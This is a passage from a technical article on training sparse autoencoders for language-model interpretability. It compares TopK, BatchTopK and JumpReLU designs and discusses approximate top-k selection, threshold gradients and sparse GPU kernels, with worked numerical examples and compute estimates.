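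A second measure, which adds no compute during training, is to initialize each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, so that the latent initially responds to the same direction it writes. In tests with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small and k = 32, most of the reduction in dead latents came from AuxK and this initialization together. With either one, the number of dead latents generally fell during training after an early peak. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents were dead.

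Only 7% of the latents in OpenAI's 16-million-latent run were dead, leaving about 15 million live, compared with about 12 million in Anthropic's L1-trained dictionary of 34 million. However, the two teams studied different language models, and the live latents may not be equally useful.

AuxK helps keep latents in use more than it improves accuracy. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that it made reconstructions only slightly better at a given L0 on Gemma 2 9B. In rare cases during large runs at OpenAI, the auxiliary loss was not a valid number. The code then set it to zero, because the whole run could otherwise have collapsed.

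### Selecting 64 values out of a million

TopK requires a partial sort over all n pre-activations of each token. In principle this can be fast, since reading the example's 2^33 pre-activations once from memory takes about 6 milliseconds, compared with 70 milliseconds for the product that computes them.

Exact selection can take far longer than the multiplication. Most of an accelerator's arithmetic power is in units that only multiply matrices, so sorting has to run on the much slower general-purpose units. In *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K*, Samaga, Yerram and colleagues (2025) compared the time needed to select the largest 2% of a layer's hidden activations in Gemma 2 9B with the time for the matrix multiplication that produced them. Selection took 27 times as long on a Google TPU v5e and 4.8 times as long on an Nvidia A100 GPU.

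A cheaper method, from *TPU-KNN* (2022), a study of nearest-neighbor search, accepts a few mistakes. It has two stages:

1. Divide the n values into buckets and keep only the largest value in each.
2. Sort these survivors and return the k largest.

The method misses one of the true top k when a larger value falls into the same bucket, so it never misses the largest. Its recall, r, is the expected share of the true top k that it finds. The original analysis puts the number of buckets needed for recall r at about (k − 1)/(1 − r). For k = 64 and a recall of 95%, the second stage sorts about 1,260 values, one per bucket, instead of a million. Samaga and colleagues later showed that half as many buckets are enough.

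JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, offers approximate top-k selection as approx_max_k, with a default recall of 95%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used it to train their TopK SAEs, which had about 131,000 latents. They describe it as much faster than exact selection but give no timings. In their test, SAEs trained with the approximation reconstructed activations about as well as those trained with exact selection at the same L0.

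That result is reassuring because the approximation restricts the SAE. A latent's position in the dictionary determines its bucket, so two latents in the same bucket can never be active on the same token. With the example's 1,260 buckets, each latent shares its bucket with about 830 others. Training can apparently work around this, perhaps by placing latents that often occur together in different buckets, but the published test used a much narrower dictionary than the example's.

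Samaga and colleagues improved the method by keeping several values per bucket, so it needs far fewer buckets for the same recall. They tested it by multiplying 1,024 vectors of length 128 by a million others and selecting the 1,024 largest results for each. The approximate methods had a recall of 99%. The times are in milliseconds on a TPU v5e.

| Method | Matrix product | Final selection | Total |
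|---|---|---|---|
| Exact selection | 7.3 | 587 | 594 |
| approx_max_k | 9.1, including the bucket stage | 118 | 127 |
| Four values per bucket, fused | 6.6, including the bucket stage | 3.5 | 10 |

The number of candidates is close to the example's dictionary width, but the vectors are 32 times shorter than the example's activations. If the vectors had length 4,096, the matrix product would take at least 43 milliseconds on this chip, while the selection time would not change. Exact selection would still take about 14 times as long as the product. The approx_max_k figure makes the method look slower than it would be for an SAE, because choosing 1,024 values at 99% recall requires about 80 times as many buckets as choosing 64 at 95% recall.

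The fused version finds the largest values in each bucket while the matrix product is still running. Longer vectors leave more time for this because each pre-activation takes longer to compute. On a TPU v5e, the general-purpose units can do about 256 operations in the time the matrix units take to compute one pre-activation from 4,096 pairs of numbers. Tracking the largest value in a bucket takes three operations. Fusion also avoids writing every pre-activation to memory. In the example, the entries kept from 1,260 buckets take about 60 MB per batch, compared with 16 GiB for the full array. AuxK would need a second list of entries, drawn from the dead latents.

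These gains are easiest to get on Google's hardware. Samaga and colleagues wrote their kernels for TPUs, and according to the documentation for TensorFlow's *tf.math.approx_max_k*, only the TPU version of the original method is optimized. *Approximate Top-k for Increased Parallelism* (2024) proposes the same generalization and provides a GPU implementation. According to its analysis, it is better to add buckets when k is tiny compared with n, as it is in an SAE, and to keep more values per bucket when k is a sizable fraction of n. Splitting the dictionary across devices makes selection even harder, because no device then holds all of a token's pre-activations.

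### The same k for every token

TopK uses the same number of latents, k, for every token. Gao and colleagues thought this was probably suboptimal and wrote that it would be better to constrain only the average number across tokens.

Text does seem to vary in how many latents it needs. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations in two language models, which is roughly the number of independent ways the activations vary. This dimension rose steadily with a token's position in the text, as the model had more context to represent. They also proved that if k is smaller than this dimension, an accurate SAE must switch between different sets of latents even for activations that lie close together. A gradual change in the language model's activations can then appear as a series of abrupt changes in which latents are active.

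TopK also overfits to the k used in training. Gao and colleagues changed k in trained SAEs without further training. Reconstruction improved as they raised k slightly above the training value, then became substantially worse, although the language model's predictions degraded less. Makhzani and Frey had also found that a slightly larger k at test time helped in image classification. The later decline probably occurs because latents ranked far below the training k never had to contribute to a reconstruction alongside higher-ranked ones, so their values are not calibrated for it.

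The remedy, Multi-TopK, trains one SAE at two levels of sparsity at once. If L(k) is the reconstruction error with k active latents, the loss becomes

L(k) + L(4k)/8

This was enough to keep reconstructions improving as the team raised k at test time, but it made reconstruction at the original k slightly worse. Both terms use the same pre-activations, so the encoder's forward product runs only once, though the sparse buffers grow because the second term keeps 256 latents per token when k = 64. HierarchicalTopK, a later design, extends the idea to every number of latents up to a maximum.

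Multi-TopK also lets a user replace TopK with a single threshold after training, so that the number of active latents varies from token to token. For an ordinary TopK SAE, Gao and colleagues found that the threshold worked as well as TopK only when the average L0 stayed below the training value. With Multi-TopK, the two rules gave nearly the same reconstruction error over the whole range of L0. A variable count brought no gain in this test, but the SAEs had been trained with a fixed one.

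### BatchTopK: one budget for the whole batch

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, let the number of active latents vary between tokens during training. BatchTopK pools the pre-activations of all B tokens in a batch and keeps the B × k largest, so the average is still exactly k per token. The loss is again the reconstruction error plus AuxK, and gradients reach only the selected latents.

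Suppose the six-latent SAE, again with k = 2, processes two tokens at a time, so it can keep four activations across both. The first token is the one from before, with positive pre-activations of 4, 3 and 1. How many of these the SAE keeps depends on the other token's pre-activations.

| Positive pre-activations of the other token | The four largest | Active latents on the first token |
|---|---|---|
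| 7, 6, 3.5, 2 | 7, 6, 4, 3.5 | 1 |
| 2, 1.5, 0.5 | 4, 3, 2, 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.9, 0.5 | 4, 3, 1, 0.9 | 3 |

This dependence would be awkward after training, because the explanation of one token would change with the other text that happened to be processed with it. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold for inference. They record the smallest positive value that survives in each of many batches and take the average:

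θ = E_X[min{zᵢⱼ(X) : zᵢⱼ(X) > 0}]

Here X is a batch, and zᵢⱼ(X) is the value of latent j on token i after the selection. In the three small batches above, the smallest values kept are 3.5, 1.5 and 0.9, so θ, their average, is about 1.97. With this threshold, the first token always has two active latents, with values 4 and 3. In real training the cutoff should vary much less between batches, because each batch contains thousands of tokens and the effects of unusual ones largely average out.

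With this threshold, inference no longer requires a sort, and the encoder is a JumpReLU with one threshold for all latents. However, L0 is no longer guaranteed. It should average about k on text similar to the training data, but it may drift on other text. Recent work still uses this method. For example, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains all of its SAEs with BatchTopK and estimates the inference threshold from statistics collected during training.

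*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) points out two weaknesses of using a single threshold for all latents: no gradient adjusts it directly, and the right cutoff may differ between latents. Some latents can then activate too often and others too rarely. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, which the paper suggests is one reason it works better at high L0.

Sharing a budget also makes the scale of the activations matter. TopK compares values only within a token. If there is no encoder bias, doubling the length of a centered activation doubles all of its pre-activations, so TopK selects the same latents. In BatchTopK, the token with the longer activation would get more active latents, leaving fewer for other tokens. Normalizing the activations to equal length, as OpenAI did for its TopK SAEs, prevents this.

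BatchTopK keeps part of TopK's systems benefit. The total number of pairs in a training batch is still fixed, at 524,288 in the example, so the buffers stay the same size. The number of pairs now varies by token, so the program must also record where each token's pairs begin. That record takes only about 32 KB, but some tokens need much more work than others.

Selection changes more, because it now covers all 2^33 pre-activations at once. The program needs only the cutoff between the values it keeps and those it drops, which it can find without a full sort by trying thresholds and counting how many values exceed each one. Makhzani and Frey had suggested a similar method for parallel versions of their algorithm, replacing the sort with repeated thresholding until k values remained. In the example, each count over pre-activations in memory would take about 6 milliseconds, so a few counts would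 add modestly to the 70 milliseconds of the encoder product.

### What the BatchTopK experiments found

Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small and one of Gemma 2 2B. Each run used one billion tokens in batches of 4,096, with k set to 16, 32 or 64. The GPT-2 dictionaries had between 3,072 and 24,576 latents, and the Gemma dictionaries had 16,384. They measured the reconstruction error and how much the model's predictions worsened when the reconstructions replaced the original activations.

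BatchTopK did better than TopK at every k on both GPT-2 and Gemma, and at nearly every dictionary width on GPT-2. On GPT-2 it also beat JumpReLU on both reconstruction error and preserving the model's predictions. On Gemma it had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at all three values of k, but it preserved the model's predictions better at k = 16 and worse at k = 32 and k = 64.

The comparison with TopK is more reliable than the one with JumpReLU, because TopK and BatchTopK had exactly the same average L0 and differed only in how they distributed it. For JumpReLU, the team had to search for penalty weights that gave roughly the right L0, and they used a single value throughout for the bandwidth, which controls JumpReLU's substitute gradient. The runs were also short compared with those of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who trained their JumpReLU SAEs on eight billion tokens.

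In the BatchTopK SAE that the team examined, the number of active latents varied widely, from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. A cluster at the low end came from the special token that marks the beginning of a text, where the language model has nothing to represent yet but TopK would still use all k latents.

The beginning marker alone can't account for the improvement. The team's sequences had up to 128 tokens, so a full-length sequence had one marker and 127 other tokens. With k = 32, using one latent on the marker instead of 32 frees 31, or about a quarter of a latent for each other token. If the flexible budget causes the improvement, most of the benefit must come from differences among ordinary tokens.

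Those differences may be larger in longer texts. OpenAI's sequences were only 64 tokens long, so neither study could show much of the growth with position that Lubana and colleagues measured. They argue that BatchTopK, like TopK, wrongly assumes the same sparsity at every position. The criticism applies less to BatchTopK, which can give later tokens more latents as long as the batch average stays at k. However, its training objective doesn't favor doing so unless those tokens also have larger pre-activations.

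## JumpReLU: a learned threshold instead of a sort

A BatchTopK encoder becomes a simple thresholding function only after training. JumpReLU is one from the first step, and each latent has its own threshold, which training adjusts along with the weights. If u is a latent's pre-activation and θ its threshold, a positive number, the latent's value is

JumpReLU_θ(u) = u if u > θ, and 0 otherwise

In 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained SAEs of this kind with a loss that penalizes L0 itself:

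‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of active latents on the token. The penalty is the same for a strong latent as for a weak one, so it causes no shrinkage and leaves no scaling loophole. ProLU also learns its threshold, but with a different substitute gradient.

The threshold θ is hard to train because it enters the loss only through a comparison with each pre-activation. Raising it from 1.000 to 1.001 changes nothing unless some token's pre-activation lies between the two values, in which case the loss jumps. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so ordinary backpropagation would never move θ from its starting value. The L0 penalty gives the encoder and decoder weights no gradient either, but this does no harm because, as in TopK, the weights only have to reduce the reconstruction error, and the thresholds control sparsity.

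### The gradient of the expected loss

The loss on any finite batch is piecewise constant in θ, but its average over all possible tokens is smooth. To find the slope of this average, consider a tiny increase δ in θ. The latent switches off on every token whose pre-activation lies between θ and θ + δ. The share of such tokens is p(θ)δ, where p is the probability density of the pre-activation.

Each of these tokens saves λ, because one fewer latent is active. It also loses the latent's contribution of θw to the reconstruction, where w is the decoder direction, of length 1. If e is the error x − x̂ with the latent still on, the squared error rises by

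‖e + θw‖² − ‖e‖² = 2θ(w·e) + θ²

The slope of the expected loss is therefore

(E[2θ(w·e) + θ² | u = θ] − λ) p(θ)

where the expectation covers only tokens whose pre-activation is exactly θ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues write the first term more compactly, as 2θ w·(x − x̂), by counting a latent exactly at its threshold as half active.

The threshold θ stops moving when switching the latent on at θ reduces the squared error by exactly λ. If the latent's value is accurate there, w·e averages zero and θ settles at √λ. But many weak pre-activations are false positives, and switching the latent on for those tokens makes the reconstruction worse. A latent with many false positives ends up with a higher threshold, which is why each latent gets its own.

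A batch almost never contains a pre-activation exactly equal to θ, so the training code uses those nearby. It counts the tokens within a window of width ε, the bandwidth, centered on θ. In the forward pass the function keeps its jump. In the backward pass, a straight-through estimator supplies made-up derivatives: −θ/ε for JumpReLU and −1/ε for the step function that counts active latents, both only inside the window and zero elsewhere. With these, the gradient for a batch of B tokens comes out as

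(1/(Bε)) Σ [2θ w·(x − x̂) − λ]

where the sum runs over the tokens in the window. The share of tokens in the window divided by ε estimates the density p(θ), and the average of the bracket over them estimates the expectation. Statisticians call this kernel density estimation. It has a familiar tradeoff: a narrow window gives noisy estimates because few tokens fall into it, and a wide one gives biased estimates because it includes tokens far from the threshold. The shape of the window seems to matter little. The DeepMind team used a rectangle and got similar results with triangular, Gaussian and other shapes.

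### One update of one threshold

Take a latent with θ = 1, a bandwidth of ε = 0.2, a penalty of λ = 1.5 and a batch of ten tokens. The window runs from 0.9 to 1.1. Six tokens have negative pre-activations, and the other four are these:

| Pre-activation | Latent active | w·(x − x̂) | Term in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.30 | yes | 0.3 | none, outside the window |
| 1.04 | yes | 0.1 | 0.2 − 1.5 = −1.3 |
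| 0.95 | no | 0.9 | 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3 |
| 0.60 | no | 0.5 | none, outside the window |

The two terms add up to −1, and dividing by Bε = 2 gives a gradient of −0.5. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 therefore raises θ to 1.005. With a penalty of 0.5 instead of 1.5, the terms would be −0.3 and 1.3, the gradient would be +0.5, and θ would fall to 0.995.

Each term is wrong on its own. For the token at 1.04, keeping the latent on reduces the squared error by about 1.29, but the formula gives only 0.2. For the token at 0.95, switching the latent on would reduce the squared error by about 0.81, but the formula gives 1.8. The two mistakes nearly cancel, so the formula's average of 1.0 is close to the true average of 1.05. The estimate relies on having about as many tokens just above the threshold as just below it.

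### The comparison on Gemma 2 9B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs, each with about 131,000 latents, on the residual stream, MLP output and attention output at layers 9, 20 and 31 of the Gemma 2 9B base model. They used 8 billion tokens to train each SAE, and trained each design at several levels of sparsity to get a curve of accuracy against L0. Their main measure was the increase in Gemma's prediction loss when the reconstructions replaced its activations.

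At equal L0, JumpReLU SAEs consistently preserved Gemma's predictions better than Gated SAEs did, and as well as TopK SAEs or slightly better. The advantage over Gated SAEs is mostly evidence about the loss, because a Gated SAE with shared encoder weights computes the same kind of function as a JumpReLU SAE but is trained with an L1 penalty and an auxiliary term. The experiment didn't include a plain ReLU SAE, so any comparison with the older L1 design is indirect.

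JumpReLU also had few dead latents without AuxK or any other revival method, whereas the original Gated recipe left around 40% dead at layer 20 despite periodically reinitializing them. However, JumpReLU and TopK had more latents active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and such latents tend to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of any dictionary, or at most 79 latents, but 79 latents each active on 10% of tokens would add about 8 to L0.

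For the interpretability test, five people rated latents without knowing which design they came from. Each person rated one latent from each of 81 SAEs with L0 values near 20, 75 or 150, for a total of 405 ratings. They saw examples from the latent's whole range of activity and answered yes, maybe or no to whether it mostly represented a single concept. The three designs got similar answers, but with 135 ratings per design, the test could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points.

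Random sampling also tends to miss very frequent latents, which are the most likely to be a problem. At a share of 0.06%, a random sample of 405 latents would contain about 0.2 of them on average. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same group, argued in 2025 that averaging the interpretability of randomly chosen latents can mislead for this reason. In an automated test on 1,000 latents per SAE, Gemini Flash wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to predict the latent's activations. TopK scored slightly higher than JumpReLU, and JumpReLU slightly higher than Gated, but these gaps were small compared with the variation within each design.

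The team called JumpReLU a mild improvement, which seems fair for one language model. All the SAEs used Adam without momentum because an earlier test had found low momentum slightly better for JumpReLU, and this choice may have favored it a little.

### No sort, but perhaps a sweep

JumpReLU is about as accurate as TopK, so the case for it rests largely on training efficiency. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that it is more efficient to train than both alternatives. A training step needs one forward and one backward pass, with no auxiliary loss. Like ReLU, the activation function treats each pre-activation separately, so it needs no partial sort. In the example with 2^20 latents, the thresholds take up only 4 MB, compared with 32 GiB for the weights.

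The paper gives no training times, and how much JumpReLU saves depends on the selection method it replaces. It saves a great deal compared with exact selection, but little compared with a fused approximate selection. Dropping AuxK saves about 10% of the compute with sparse kernels and more without them.

Bussmann and colleagues, who designed BatchTopK, object that these savings leave out tuning, because JumpReLU, like the L1 design, needs a search for the λ that gives a chosen L0. Their own search shows how poorly λ carries over between models:

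| Language model | λ for L0 near 16 | λ for L0 near 32 | λ for L0 near 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.004 | 0.0018 | 0.0008 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

To raise L0 fourfold, they had to cut λ by a factor of 5 on GPT-2 and 20 on Gemma. They also complain that DeepMind compared SAEs with clearly different sparsity because it picked the ones nearest to each target L0. This matters for the human ratings but hardly for the accuracy results, which are reported as whole curves.

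The objection about compute is stronger, because one extra run to correct L0 doubles the compute for that dictionary, which is more than AuxK would have added even with dense arithmetic. JumpReLU in its original form therefore saves compute mainly for someone who would keep every run of the sweep anyway.

### Aiming at a chosen L0

The DeepMind paper already contained a reply. The same estimator works for other losses built on counting, including one that penalizes the distance from a target T:

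λ(‖z‖₀/T − 1)²

This pushes the thresholds up when too many latents are active and down when too few are. In a test on the residual stream after layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with λ = 1, the SAEs ended close to their targets and were about as accurate as those trained with the ordinary penalty. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind later used a quadratic L0 penalty for all of its Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries and added a second penalty that kept latents from activating too often.

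The formula has two side effects. First, the penalty's slope is zero at the target, where activating more latents still reduces reconstruction error, so L0 should settle slightly above T. Second, the loss as written applies to each token separately, so it also penalizes variation in L0 between tokens, which removes some of the flexibility that distinguishes JumpReLU from TopK. Averaging L0 over the batch before squaring avoids this second effect.

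Another approach keeps the ordinary penalty and adjusts λ during the run. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark on synthetic data whose true features are known, needed JumpReLU and L1-trained SAEs at the same L0 as their other designs. They wrote a controller that multiplies λ by a factor m, which starts at 1. After each batch, it updates a running average L of the measured L0 and computes

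Δ = 0.0003 · g · tanh(10 · |L − T|/T)

It then multiplies m by 1 + Δ if L is above the target and by 1 − Δ if L is below it. The factor g is normally 1 but drops to 0.01 while L is already moving toward the target, which prevents overshooting.

If the target is 25 and L is stuck at 40, the tanh is almost exactly 1, so λ grows by 0.03% per step and doubles in about 2,300 steps. Once L0 starts falling, the growth slows a hundredfold. The benchmark's runs have about 195,000 steps, which leaves plenty of time to correct λ. The controller adds only a few arithmetic operations per step, and it made it possible to train SAEs at L0 values from 15 to 45 without a sweep for each.

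Whether L0 approaches the target from above or below may matter. In a toy model, *Sparse but Wrong* found that BatchTopK SAEs recovered fully when L0 started too high and decreased to the correct value, but many latents stayed wrong when it started too low and increased.

Neither method guarantees the target as TopK does. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on a small one-layer language model with the squared loss and a target of 256. Without noise, L0 was 269.5, about 5% too high, as expected given that the squared loss has no slope at the target. They then added random noise to the pre-activations before the threshold, which makes the SAE variational. The average L0 rose to 331 with a noise standard deviation of 0.22, but fell to 203 at 0.37 and 122 at 0.61. They attribute the low values at the higher noise levels to noise pushing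 pre-activations below the thresholds faster than the loss could lower the thresholds.

Ordinary SAEs have no such noise, so the 5% miss is more relevant for most users. It is small enough for most purposes, though perhaps not for a close comparison between designs. The larger misses show that the target may not hold when the encoder is changed.

### Why thresholds can be slow to learn

A threshold receives no gradient from a token whose pre-activation falls outside its window, however large the error on that token. How fast the threshold trains therefore depends on its starting value, the bandwidth and the scale of the activations.

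Rajamanoharan and colleagues scale activations to a mean squared length of 1 and set both ε and the initial θ to 0.001. In the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, which has 3,584 dimensions, the dot product of a scaled activation with a random direction is typically about 0.017. The initial threshold is small by comparison, so nearly half of the latents should be active at first, as in the L1 design. Roughly 100 tokens of a 4,096-token batch should fall into each latent's window. If the pre-activations kept their initial bell-shaped distribution, an L0 of 100 would require thresholds near 0.053, where less than one token per batch would fall into the window on average.

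The climb from 0.001 to 0.053 also takes time. To keep θ positive, the code trains its logarithm, with a learning rate of 0.00007. Adam moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate per step on average, so θ can grow by roughly 0.007% per step. If only the thresholds changed, the climb would take at least 57,000 steps, or about 230 million tokens, and longer as the windows empty. A larger λ would hardly speed it up, because Adam divides each gradient by its typical size.

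This rough estimate fits one team's experience. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a post by the team behind *Sparse but Wrong*, says that training with the original recipe looked broken for most of a run. L0 hardly fell, and raising the penalty seemed to have no effect until after about a billion tokens. The team needed around 2 billion tokens per SAE and never got the recipe to work in a toy model. DeepMind's runs of 8 billion tokens were long enough to hide the problem. Bussmann and colleagues reached an L0 of 16 to 64 within a billion tokens, but with a learning rate four times as high.

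The extra settings can also be awkward to choose. The DeepMind team found that a bandwidth of 0.001 worked across models, layers and sites once the activations were normalized, but Rajamanoharan later commented that a single bandwidth is too wide for some latents, and that fixing this would require a reliable way to adapt it during training. Zhu et al. (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, found SAE training very sensitive to differences in scale between models and layers, and dividing the activations by their overall standard deviation made it stable again. They started their JumpReLU thresholds at 0.5, which is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the activations.

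Learning thresholds can ruin a run that was going well. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies a related design with thresholds for both positive and negative values, and keeps them frozen for the first 40,000 or 80,000 steps. At the site with the widest range of activation sizes, the loss rose to more than three times its earlier level and stayed there. In the reported run, the rise began a median of 8 steps after threshold training started. Resetting a dead latent's threshold whenever the code revived that latent suppressed the collapse.

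### Anthropic's recipe

In January 2025, Anthropic published a version of JumpReLU training that changes the bandwidth, the penalty and the starting point. It uses a bandwidth of ε = 2 for activations scaled to an average length of √d. For d = 4,096, that is about 0.03 in DeepMind's units, or about 30 times the original bandwidth. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso retuned JumpReLU for their synthetic data and chose a similar bandwidth relative to activation length, using 1 for activations with an average length of 28.

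The penalty is no longer an exact count. It is

λ Σᵢ tanh(4zᵢ‖wᵢ‖)

where wᵢ is the decoder column of latent i. Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues, in *Tanh Penalty in Dictionary Learning*, had described a penalty of this kind at Anthropic before. For a latent with strength zᵢ‖wᵢ‖ = 1, the tanh is already 0.999, so the sum is close to L0. Unlike a count, though, it has an ordinary slope for weak latents, so it can train the encoder and decoder as well as the thresholds. Sparsity then doesn't have to wait for the thresholds to climb.

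The slope brings back a little shrinkage, but only for weak latents. With λ = 20, the same calculation as for the L1 penalty gives a shortfall of about 0.05 for a latent of strength 1 and almost none for one of strength 2. Under the older L1 recipe, the shortfall was 2.5 at any strength.

Anthropic also chooses each latent's encoder bias from a sample of data so that about 10,000 latents are active per token at the start of training. In the example dictionary, this is 1% of the latents instead of half. Stored sparsely, the activations for a batch of 8,192 tokens then take about 0.5 GB, compared with 24 GiB for a half-active layer. The penalty weight rises from zero to around 10 or 20 over the entire run.

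The initial encoder weights are so small that, in the example, pre-activations differ from the bias by only about 0.002. The thresholds start at about 1.1, so the window runs from 0.1 to 2.1 and every latent's pre-activation falls inside it on every token. All the thresholds therefore get a gradient immediately, but each gradient needs the dot product of the error with the latent's decoder direction, even on tokens where the latent is inactive. Early in training, this requires a full dense product that sparse kernels can't avoid. With DeepMind's narrow window, the same bell-curve estimate gives only about 10 extra latents per token at an L0 of 100.

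A final loss term, the pre-act loss, keeps latents from dying. It penalizes each inactive latent in proportion to how far it is below its threshold, with a weight of 0.000003. Anthropic's formula calculates this distance from the latent's output, which is zero whenever the latent is inactive, so the term can lower the threshold but not strengthen the encoder's response. *Sparse but Wrong* uses the pre-activation instead, which allows both and fits the name better. In that form, each latent's gradient is the same constant on all tokens where it is inactive. A program can therefore sum the inputs over the batch once, then subtract the few tokens where each latent is active, without another large matrix product.

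Anthropic reported that the pre-act loss was extremely helpful against dead latents, but said it had not extensively tested the individual choices, so it's unclear which of them matter most. The main evidence that the whole recipe trains more easily is the experience reported in *Sparse but Wrong*, where it behaved like L1 training. L0 responded to changes in λ, and runs needed far fewer tokens.

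It also worked in their toy model, where 11 features were active on average. L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of λ instead of changing smoothly. This helps if you want the SAE to find the right sparsity by itself, but it makes any other L0 harder to reach by tuning λ.

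## Sparse kernels: computing only with the active latents

To skip the zeros in the hidden layer, a program has to store the active latents as a short list of indices and values and use kernels that work directly from that list. This is easiest in the decoder.

### Fetching, scaling and adding

For each token, a sparse decoder reads the first index in the list, fetches that latent's decoder direction from memory, multiplies it by the latent's value and adds the result to a running total. It repeats this for all k active latents. In pseudocode, where W[i] is the decoder direction of latent i:

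```
for each token t, in parallel:
    total = b_pre
    for j = 1 to k:
        i = index[t, j]
        total = total + value[t, j] * W[i]
    reconstruction[t] = total
```

In the six-latent SAE from the TopK example, latents 1 and 3 had values 4 and 3. The kernel reads only their two directions, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and returns (4, 0, 3), the same output as the dense decoder.

The speed of the fetch depends on how the program arranges the decoder in memory. The usual layout stores the weights of all n latents for the first output dimension, then all n for the second, and so on. In the example with 2^20 latents, the 4,096 numbers of one decoder direction would then lie 2 MiB apart. A GPU reads memory in blocks of at least 32 bytes, so it would load a whole block for each two-byte number and read 16 times as much data as it needs. Gao and colleagues therefore store the decoder transposed,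 which makes each direction one continuous 8 KiB stretch.

Using one kernel for all the steps also reduces memory use and traffic. The simplest program copies the fetched directions into a temporary array, scales them and then adds them up. In the example, that array would take 4 GiB per batch, and writing it and reading it back would triple the memory traffic. PyTorch's embedding_bag function, originally meant for adding up word vectors, fetches, scales and sums in one kernel and keeps the running total on the chip.

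### Why the decoder does not run 16,384 times faster

With 64 active latents out of 1,048,576, the sparse decoder does 16,384 times less arithmetic than the dense one. An accelerator could finish the remaining 4.3 billion or so operations per batch in a few microseconds. But the decoder must also fetch B × k = 524,288 directions of 8 KiB each, or 4.3 GB. Memory bandwidth therefore limits its speed, because it does only one operation per byte fetched and the chip could do hundreds.

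The SXM version of Nvidia's H100 can move 3.35 × 10^12 bytes and do about 989 × 10^12 16-bit operations per second. At those peak rates, fetching the directions takes 1.3 milliseconds and the dense multiplication takes 71 milliseconds, so the sparse decoder is about 55 times faster. The newer B200 has over twice the bandwidth and arithmetic speed, so the ratio hardly changes.

The same estimate works for other dictionaries. If a chip does P operations and moves M bytes per second, the dense product takes 2Bnd/P seconds. The sparse one takes 2Bkd/M, because each 16-bit number takes two bytes. Dividing the two gives

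speed-up ≈ (n/k) × (M/P)

The batch size and the activation length cancel. On an H100, P/M is about 295, so a sparse decoder is faster than a dense one only if fewer than one latent in 295 is active. With 65,536 latents and k = 64, it would be 3.5 times faster, and above k = 222 it would be slower. With 16 million latents and k = 64, it would be almost 900 times faster.

This formula is a rough guide. It assumes a batch large enough for arithmetic to limit the dense product, and it ignores the cache, a small on-chip memory that holds recently used data. The directions of latents that are active on many tokens may stay in the cache, which makes the decoder faster than the formula predicts. Uneven work and irregular memory access make it slower. The formula comes close to at least one practical setting. The OpenMOSS SAE training library has an optional sparse kernel with a default sparsity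 threshold of 0.996, or one active latent in 250.

### Two kernels for the backward pass

Gao and colleagues use two main kernels. DenseSparseMatmul multiplies a dense matrix by a sparse one, as the decoder does. MatmulAtSparseIndices multiplies two dense matrices but computes only chosen entries of the result. Together they cover four of the six large products in a training step:

| Computation | Kernel | Work for each active latent on a token |
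|---|---|---|
| Decoder forward | DenseSparseMatmul | Add value × decoder direction to the reconstruction |
| Latent gradient | MatmulAtSparseIndices | Take the dot product of the error and the decoder direction |
| Decoder gradient | DenseSparseMatmul | Add value × error to the gradient of the decoder direction |
| Encoder gradient | DenseSparseMatmul | Add latent gradient × centered activation to the gradient of the encoder direction |

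The sparse kernel's results are exact. A dense program computes the gradient of every latent and then sets all but k to zero, whereas the sparse kernel computes only those k. In the six-latent example, it takes two dot products instead of six. JumpReLU needs a slightly longer list of latents, because inactive latents just below their thresholds also contribute to the thresholds' gradients.

The two weight gradients are harder to compute efficiently than the reconstruction. Each token has its own reconstruction, but many tokens can share a latent, and all of them add to the same row of the gradient. One solution is atomic addition, in which the hardware keeps simultaneous additions to the same number from overwriting each other. This gets slow when a latent is active on many tokens. Another is to sort the list by latent, so that one group of threads can add up all the contributions to a given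 row.

*Sparse GPU Kernels for Deep Learning* (2020) describes general versions of both kernels for networks with sparse weights. Training such networks also involves this kind of reordering, but a program can reuse the new order until the pattern of nonzero weights changes. An SAE's active latents change with every batch, so the program has to sort again at each step. The 2020 kernels also could not use the GPU's matrix units, but that would matter little here because the general-purpose units can easily handle one operation per byte.

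### Where the factor of six comes from

Gao and colleagues put the theoretical gain at up to 6x, because only one of the six products, the encoder's forward product, stays dense. This figure comes from counting operations, and they don't report a separate timing for the sparse kernels. They report that in practice the encoder's forward product takes much of the compute and the pre-activations take much of the memory.

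Part of the sixfold gain comes from the pre-bias shortcut in the first section, which a dense program can also use. Compared with a dense program that already uses the shortcut, sparse kernels can save at most a factor of five.

The remaining work reduces the gain further. The table estimates the time for each part of a step in the example, except selecting the active latents, on the hypothetical accelerator from the first section (10^15 operations and 3 × 10^12 bytes per second).

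| Part of the step | Dense, ms | Sparse, ms |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward | 70 | 70 |
| Decoder forward | 70 | 1.4 |
| Latent gradient | 70 | 1.4 |
| Decoder gradient | 70 | 7 |
| Encoder gradient | 70 | 7 |
| Adam update | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 432 | 168 |

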